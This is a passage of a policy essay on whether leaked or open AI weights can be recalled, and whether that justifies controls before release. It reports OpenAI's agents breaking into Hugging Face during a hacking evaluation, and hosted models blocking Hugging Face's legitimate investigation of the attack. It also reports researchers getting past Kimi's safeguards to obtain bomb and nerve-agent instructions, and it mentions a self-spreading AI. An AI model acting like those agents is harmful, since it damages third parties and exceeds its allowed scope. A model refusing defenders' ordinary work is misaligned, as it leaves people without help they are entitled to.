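Blocking would probably work best in the first hours after a leak, when few people have the files and most others depend on one or two links to get them. With LLaMA, authorities would have had to act in early March 2023, before Presser's copy and the new torrents appeared. They would also have needed help from other countries, since users anywhere could keep sharing the files.

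Internet providers might be more useful against secret training. A developer who split a training run among many small data centres to avoid a threshold would have to send data between them regularly. Barnett suggests that providers could look for this traffic, though a skilled developer might disguise it. He also cites a RAND study of more drastic measures, such as shutting down the internet worldwide, against an AI system that spreads by itself. Even these might fail, and they would do enormous damage.

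Network controls involve monitoring far more people than the other measures do, because everyone's traffic passes through the same providers. They would also give providers and governments a file-blocking system that officials could later use against other material. A government could limit this danger by requiring a court order for each block and publishing the list of blocked files, but people could then learn from the list what to look for.

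## Does futile recall justify or cause upstream control?

Recovering every copy of a released model is practically impossible, and the strictest ways of preventing new copies would involve closely supervising developers, chip owners and internet users. The failure of recall might justify such control, or it might cause governments to adopt it. A government can have a good reason for a control and never act on it, or adopt it for different reasons, so each claim needs its own evidence.

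### The argument in five steps

The argument that failed recall justifies control runs as follows:

1. Once weights are public, nobody can recall all the copies.
2. Some models would do grave harm if anyone could run them.
3. Action after release can't keep that harm at an acceptable level.
4. Control must therefore come before release.
5. Effective control before release needs broad powers over developers, hardware and networks.

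Advocates conclude that governments need these powers. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, rejects a similar argument. She thinks Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make it most clearly. They want to stop dangerous models from spreading to terrorists and criminals by tracking advanced chips, securing weights, and building safeguards that make models less useful to attackers.

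Critics agree that effective control would need broad powers, but they consider those powers worse than the danger and conclude that governments should refuse even the first restriction. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, took this view in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), four months after the LLaMA leak. He argued that limits on training could work only if governments monitored all computers, because people could pool their gaming machines over the internet to train a model. He quoted Yo Shavit, a supporter of chip monitoring, who had warned that complete enforcement would mean "surveilling and policing individual citizens' use of their personal computers".

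However, if the first four steps are right, anyone who rejects the powers has to accept the harm. Toner complains that many supporters of open models show that strict control would be oppressive and ineffective, then stop without addressing the danger. To avoid accepting the harm, critics have to show that the danger is smaller than advocates think, that society can deal with it after release, or that modest controls would be enough.

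Nobody seriously disputes that complete recall is impossible, including the companies that defended open weights in July 2026.

### How much danger a release adds

People could do harm with almost any capable model, so the useful measure is how much more harm a release lets them do than they already could with other models, search engines and textbooks. NTIA's 2024 report used this comparison, often called marginal risk.

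Suppose 100 groups attempt a certain kind of attack each year, and each has a 1% chance of success with existing tools, so on average one attack succeeds. If a new open model raises the chance to 1.5%, it adds an average of one successful attack every two years. If an equally good model is already public, the new one adds almost no successful attacks, even if half the attackers switch to it. Finding a model on a criminal's computer therefore does not prove that its release made the crime more likely.

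How much danger a release adds also depends on the attacker. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* points out that a state with its own powerful models gains little from an open one, while a small group may have no alternative. A release can therefore add little to the danger from China but much more to the danger from a criminal gang.

The evidence against the open models released so far is thin by this test. Nobody has linked the leaked LLaMA to a serious crime, and OpenAI found that the misuse version of gpt-oss was little better at biology than existing open models. In 2026, researchers at the security company Mindgard got around the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an earlier open model from Moonshot. CBS News reported that after they had worked on it for a week, the model was producing instructions for bombs and nerve agents. This shows how weak the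 safeguards were, but measuring added risk would also require checking whether the instructions worked and whether the same user could have found them elsewhere.

Özcan and colleagues warn against treating the absence of a catastrophe as evidence of safety. It is some evidence about the models people have already used, but weak evidence about much more capable ones. In February 2026, Anthropic could not rule out that its best model would help a state develop weapons of mass destruction, and open models have been catching up quickly. It is therefore plausible that some models that may soon be public would do grave harm no matter who has them, though this is unproven for models that are already public.

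People disagree about what to do in the meantime. The signatories of the July letter that Microsoft published want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Dario Amodei replied in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* that tests before release should settle whether open models are more dangerous, instead of either side assuming the answer. His approach suits an irreversible decision better, because a developer that withholds a safe model for six months loses only six months of benefits. But tests help only if someone decides beforehand what result would be bad enough to stop a release. Otherwise, a developer can wait indefinitely for certainty that no test can provide.

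### Defence after release

Action after release includes much more than trying to recover leaked copies. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given ability once it has spread to a given extent. The paper recommends adaptation alongside control, because control blocks beneficial uses and becomes less feasible as more developers build advanced models.

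Computer security is the most encouraging example. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology", discuss fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until it fails. For years, fuzzers have found flaws faster than people can. Anyone can download these programs, but they became mainly defensive tools because companies know their own systems better than attackers do and can test them first. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes were painful, and that for a time teenagers could bring down major websites.

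In biology, an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can require synthetic DNA companies to screen orders, and can track dangerous materials. Toner also lists vaccines against whole families of viruses, stocks of protective equipment and better disease monitoring as defenses, though she stresses that she is not an expert in the field.

These defences work against leaked, open and foreign models, and also against attackers who use no AI. That is a great advantage over rules for developers, which do nothing about a model from a developer they don't cover. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* predicts that the result will look more like fraud prevention or cybersecurity than nuclear weapons control.

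But somebody has to build the defences, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has done little because this kind of work needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies. Hospitals, schools and power grids remain poorly protected. An advocate of upstream control can fairly reply that merely proposing defences does not make a release safe.

### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

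An incident in July 2026 tested the claim that defenders need open models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation of the agents' hacking abilities. When Hugging Face investigated, it tried to analyze the attackers' code with advanced hosted models, including Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards blocked the work as a suspected attack, according to CBS News. Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published a month earlier, and ran it on its own machines, which let it keep control of the evidence.

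In this case, an open model helped the defenders when hosted models did not. An American ban on Chinese weights would have deprived the victim of a useful tool without stopping the attack, which came from an American company's closed models. The Atlantic Council cites the episode as evidence that the dangers do not depend on whether a model is open or closed, or American or Chinese.

It is only one case, though, and open weights were not the only possible solution. Anthropic could have given approved investigators a version with looser filters, if the two companies had arranged this before the attack. Hugging Face also hosts open models and signed the July letter, so it has an interest in how people interpret the story. The stronger lesson is that safeguards that don't distinguish investigators from attackers hinder defenders when they most need help.

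### Punishing misuse

Howard would regulate how people use models rather than how developers build them. He argues that someone who misuses a general-purpose tool should be liable, and that its maker usually should not. He would also make companies disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. JP Schnapper-Casteras, who wrote the Atlantic Council article, similarly wants regulators to focus on "conduct, not code". He is general counsel of a venture capital firm that invests in technology and AI.

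Punishment works best against common, limited harms, such as fraud and harassment, committed by people the police can find. It works much worse against rare disasters. If a group with $1 million causes $10 billion in damage, a court can recover at most 0.01% of the loss, and imprisoning the people who start an epidemic does not end it. Defence and punishment together can probably keep most harms from open models at a level society accepts from other technologies. The claim that action after release is not enough is convincing mainly for biological weapons and perhaps for attacks on critical infrastructure.

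Howard's distinction between development and use has also become harder to maintain. He wrote that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But OpenAI's agents damaged another company during an internal test. If testing counts as use, as Howard could reply, then rules about use would have to apply inside laboratories, before any release.

### The lead of a leaked model

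If someone leaked the best closed model today, attackers would gain abilities that no open model offers, but only until an open model caught up. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Epoch AI that open models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. By 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap at a few months at most, and Truth on the Market published an estimate that it might be a matter of quarters. The open model GLM-5.2 was about as good overall as a Claude model released four months earlier.

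These estimates mostly concern general ability. An open model can match a closed one in mathematics and programming but still trail it in biology, so the gap for a particular danger may be longer or shorter than estimated.

Toner calls the time between when an ability first appears and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what is coming and can prepare. The value of a few months depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose a new model reveals a set of weaknesses, and defenders halve the number still unfixed at regular intervals. The table shows what remains unfixed when attackers get the same ability.

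| Time needed to fix half of the remaining weaknesses | Left after 3 months | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 13% | 2% | 0.02% |
| 3 months | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 1 year | 84% | 71% | 50% |
| 3 years | 94% | 89% | 79% |

A six-month delay greatly helps a company that updates its browser every few weeks, but does little for a hospital that replaces its equipment once a decade or a vaccine programme that takes years. Short delays therefore help least where Amodei fears the worst attacks. This supports his view that governments can't rely on defenders to keep up, but also Kapoor and Narayanan's view that a few months of secrecy can't replace long-term preparation.

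The short gap partly depends on policy, though critics sometimes treat it as fixed. If American and Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, the gap would grow and a leaked model would stay unusually dangerous for longer, so preventing a leak would matter more. As long as developers keep publishing models that are almost as good, even perfect security at OpenAI or Anthropic delays public access to similar capabilities by only a few months. A leak might also shorten the gap, since other developers could train on the leaked model's answers without a provider to limit or notice them.

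### From failed recall to control before release

If recall fails and later measures fall short, the period before release is the last good chance to prevent the harm. But this does not show that control at that stage would work, or do more good than damage. Advocates of such control still have to show that a regulator could recognise dangerous models in advance and that its rules would apply to the developers who matter.

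Many of those developers are outside American control. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the previous year, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (August 2026). Amodei accepts that mandatory tests would have to be global and would need the Chinese government's agreement. He thinks agreement may be possible on biological weapons, because China has as much reason to fear them as anyone.

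Amodei favours upstream control mainly for reasons other than the difficulty of recalling weights. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for conquest or repression. He thinks this danger does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army. He would deny China advanced chips even if every leaked model could be recalled. The difficulty of recall does matter to his second concern, misuse, but there he asks for tests rather than a ban. He argues that banning American companies from using Chinese models would be pointless because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to use them for terrorism.

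### Whether narrow measures stay narrow

Howard mainly objects to what the first restriction might lead to. A licensing board would decide who could build the most powerful technology in the world, and the companies it approved would use their advantage to get further ahead. Everyone else would have a strong reason to steal the weights, which would create pressure for still more control. The rules would be unnecessary if AI turned out to be only moderately powerful, and if it became extremely powerful, they would leave a few companies and officials with more power than any state. He also doubts that governments could reverse this, citing leaded petrol, which stayed in use for decades after people knew it was poisonous because it was profitable.

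Kapoor and Narayanan share the worry but are more selective. They call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts before any harm has occurred, restricts people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses the normal process of lawmaking. They regard export controls on chips as modest and voluntary tests before release as fairly mild. They ask people who want more whether they would also restrict open weights, require approval for every new model, or limit researchers' travel. Anyone who can't say where to stop, they argue, should expect the demands to grow.

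Toner offers the best way to judge which measures will grow. She distinguishes policies that target the most advanced models of the moment from policies meant to keep a fixed ability, such as designing a virus, out of everyone's hands. The second kind has to expand as training gets cheaper. She compares this to a world in which bombs need less uranium every year, until the authorities have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

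By this standard, the main proposals of 2025 and 2026 differ considerably.

| Proposal | Aim | Pressure to expand |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Give defenders time | Low, because each delay ends |
| Mandatory tests of the most capable models | Find dangers before release | Low if the rule covers only the newest models, high if it covers every model with a dangerous ability |
| Chip export controls | Limit large computing clusters abroad | Moderate, because buyers look for ways around them |
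| Scheduled open releases after independent tests | Compete with Chinese open models | Low, because companies choose to take part |
| Tiers of access run by regulators | Decide who may use which abilities | High if the tiers stay fixed |

The proposal for scheduled releases comes from the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. American laboratories want an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute would grant it only to companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones but safe enough to publish, and the institute admits that the range between the two may be narrow. That range could disappear if Chinese developers published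 a dangerous model, because an American model good enough to compete with it might fail the evaluation.

Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks are manageable. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) go further and propose putting regulators in charge of access. Students and the public could use limited models anonymously and download their weights. Researchers and businesses would have to register for more capable models, with stricter conditions for greater capability. Only approved organisations could use the most powerful models, with all use recorded, and nobody could download them.

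To choose a tier, a regulator would assess what a model can do, how independently it acts, how serious its field of use is, what its developer intends, and what the developer has shown about its safety. The regulator would then apply the highest tier warranted by any one of these factors. A model with modest capabilities could therefore fall in the top tier if it can act for long periods without supervision.

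Toh and Jain define the top tier partly as models at or near the frontier, which keeps moving. If the boundary moves with it, a model that only approved organisations may use this year could become downloadable in a few years, with the same dangerous abilities. The system would then delay access to those abilities, much as Toner recommends. If the boundary stays where it is, the top tier will eventually include models that run on a laptop, and regulators will have to check the identity of laptop owners. Toh and Jain acknowledge that their system would not eliminate misuse, but they don't choose between these options.

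Some past restrictions shrank over time, while others grew. In the 1990s, the US government put export controls on encryption software, investigated a programmer who had released some, and proposed guaranteed access to private messages. Courts and officials later abandoned most of these restrictions. By contrast, Kapoor and Narayanan note that after anarchists began using dynamite, the government expanded surveillance and kept the new powers.

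The recent American record is mixed too. The government withdrew its export rule for closed weights and lifted the order against Fable after 19 days. But its chip controls expanded from sales to rented computing power, and Congress was considering compulsory location checks. One version of the AI Overwatch Act lawmakers circulated in November would have permanently banned selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Hardware controls have therefore expanded much as critics predicted, though mostly to slow China down rather than to keep models from criminals.

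Whether to refuse the first restriction depends on how likely it is to lead to others. Suppose a testing rule prevents 10 units of harm and causes 2, but might lead to a surveillance system that does 30 units of net harm. If the chance of that outcome is 20%, the rule has an expected net benefit of 2 units (10 − 2 − 6). If the chance is 40%, it has an expected net harm of 4 units (10 − 2 − 12). Nobody can estimate this probability well, but lawmakers can reduce it by giving the rule an expiry date, a narrow purpose written into the law, and review by a court.

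Refusing every restriction carries a similar risk. A government that has neither tested models nor strengthened its defences may react to a disaster with far harsher measures than anyone now proposes. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if policymakers don't invest in defences, they may be forced into restrictions that are more burdensome and less effective.

The argument therefore justifies some control before release, but not the broad powers in its last step. Securing unreleased weights and testing the most capable models make sense even if they gain only a few months. Permanent control of a fixed ability would need much stronger evidence that the ability is catastrophic and that defences can't keep up with it.

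### The American record from 2023 to 2025

The American record before 2026 does not fit the claim that the failure of recall caused upstream control. If that claim were true, governments would have tightened their rules after irreversible releases, and the new rules would have restricted the publication of weights.

The LLaMA leak led to a letter from two senators but no restriction. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, whether or not they planned to publish the weights. The order also commissioned NTIA's report on open weights, so the leak may have helped put the subject on the agenda. But although NTIA knew that nobody could recall published weights, its 2024 report, as Toh and Jain summarise it, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions and advised the government to build the capacity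 to monitor the risks and act if they grew.

In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced export controls on closed weights but exempted open ones. Just Security links this exemption to the backlash against California's SB 1047. The futility of recall may even have discouraged control here, since an export licence can't restrict access to a file that is already public.

DeepSeek's success that month prompted Hawley's proposed import ban, which failed. The Trump administration revoked Biden's executive order, and a White House adviser's public statement suggested growing support for American leadership in open-weight AI, according to Özcan and colleagues. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, promised a supportive environment for open models.

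Published weights were impossible to recall in both 2023 and 2026, and for most of that time policy towards them stayed permissive or became more so. Because the impossibility of recall did not change, it can't by itself explain why the debate changed in 2026, though it could have made other events seem more urgent.

### What changed in 2026

The June order against Anthropic concerned a hosted model, which the company could switch off. The debate about open weights followed in July, when several events came within nine days:

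- On 16 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3.
- On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.
- On 22 July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable and of using restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, threatened sanctions.
- By 23 July, members of the House had proposed a "kill switch" bill.
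- On 24 July, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies published their letter in defence of open weights.

Rivalry with China explains much of this. Truth on the Market points out that the government's complaint concerned fraudulent access and smuggled chips, not open weights as such. Kratsios could have made the same accusations if Moonshot had kept K3 on its own servers. Two House committee chairmen had similar motives for their November report. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes their concerns as dependence on cheap Chinese models, the security of American systems, and distillation. The chairmen wanted to ban Chinese models from federal systems and sensitive infrastructure, not from private computers. They had begun their investigation in April, three months before K3 appeared.

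Fear of AI hacking was a separate cause. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, and that its sponsors introduced it in response to OpenAI's breach, though no leak had occurred. A kill switch also works only on models that someone still controls, so it would be an odd response to the discovery that published weights can't be recalled.

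By September, Senate negotiators were drafting a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That power could apply to an open model before publication, so the draft is the closest measure in this record to the control that the five-step argument recommends. However, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported on a bill that would instead promote American open models, while publicising the risks of Chinese ones.

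Voters added to the pressure. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of respondents in an exit poll after the November elections said AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their choice. Many were worried about electricity and jobs, which have little to do with copies of model weights. A scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, the suspected chip smuggler, also strengthened the push for stricter chip laws that month.

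### Who gains from control

Companies that sell closed models would gain customers if governments restricted open ones, so their commercial interests might also explain the turn to upstream control. Anthropic is the company most often accused of this motive, and Amodei wrote his reply partly to deny it. But Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed the letter, although they too sell mostly closed models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as the only leading laboratory that declined to sign. This suggests that most of the established companies were not jointly seeking a ban.

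Signing is easy, however, and companies can pursue the same interest in other ways. OpenAI's Dean Ball argued in July that open models discourage investment in better ones and would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public service. Measures against distillation would also protect closed providers without restricting anyone's right to publish weights.

The defenders of open weights have commercial interests of their own. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run these models, and many other signatories host them or build products on them. By early August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed. A separate letter of 22 July, from the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies, was more direct about money. It called a ban on foreign models "a tax on intelligence" and cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who replied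 used open-weight models in their products. In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open models and mentioned their lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

These interests help explain why the threats made in July did not become a general ban. We can't infer from them which side is right about the danger, because a company can profit from a true argument as easily as from a false one.

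### How futility shaped the choice of target

The failure of recall probably affected which controls officials considered more than whether they sought control at all. Once Moonshot had published K3, Washington could not switch it off as it had switched off Fable. It could still target the company's chips, its access to American models, and the American businesses that hosted or used its weights, and officials discussed all of these. Amodei supports chip controls partly for the same reason. His main aim is to limit authoritarian governments, but he adds that the controls also hamper the training of models that American law can't reach.

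The influence of failed recall on chip controls is hard to separate from rivalry with China, which would have made chips an attractive target anyway. The United States restricted chip sales to China before LLaMA existed. A better test would be a dangerous open model from a developer in the United States or a close ally, because officials would have no foreign rival to punish. If they responded with new rules on publishing weights, the failure of recall would be a much more likely cause.
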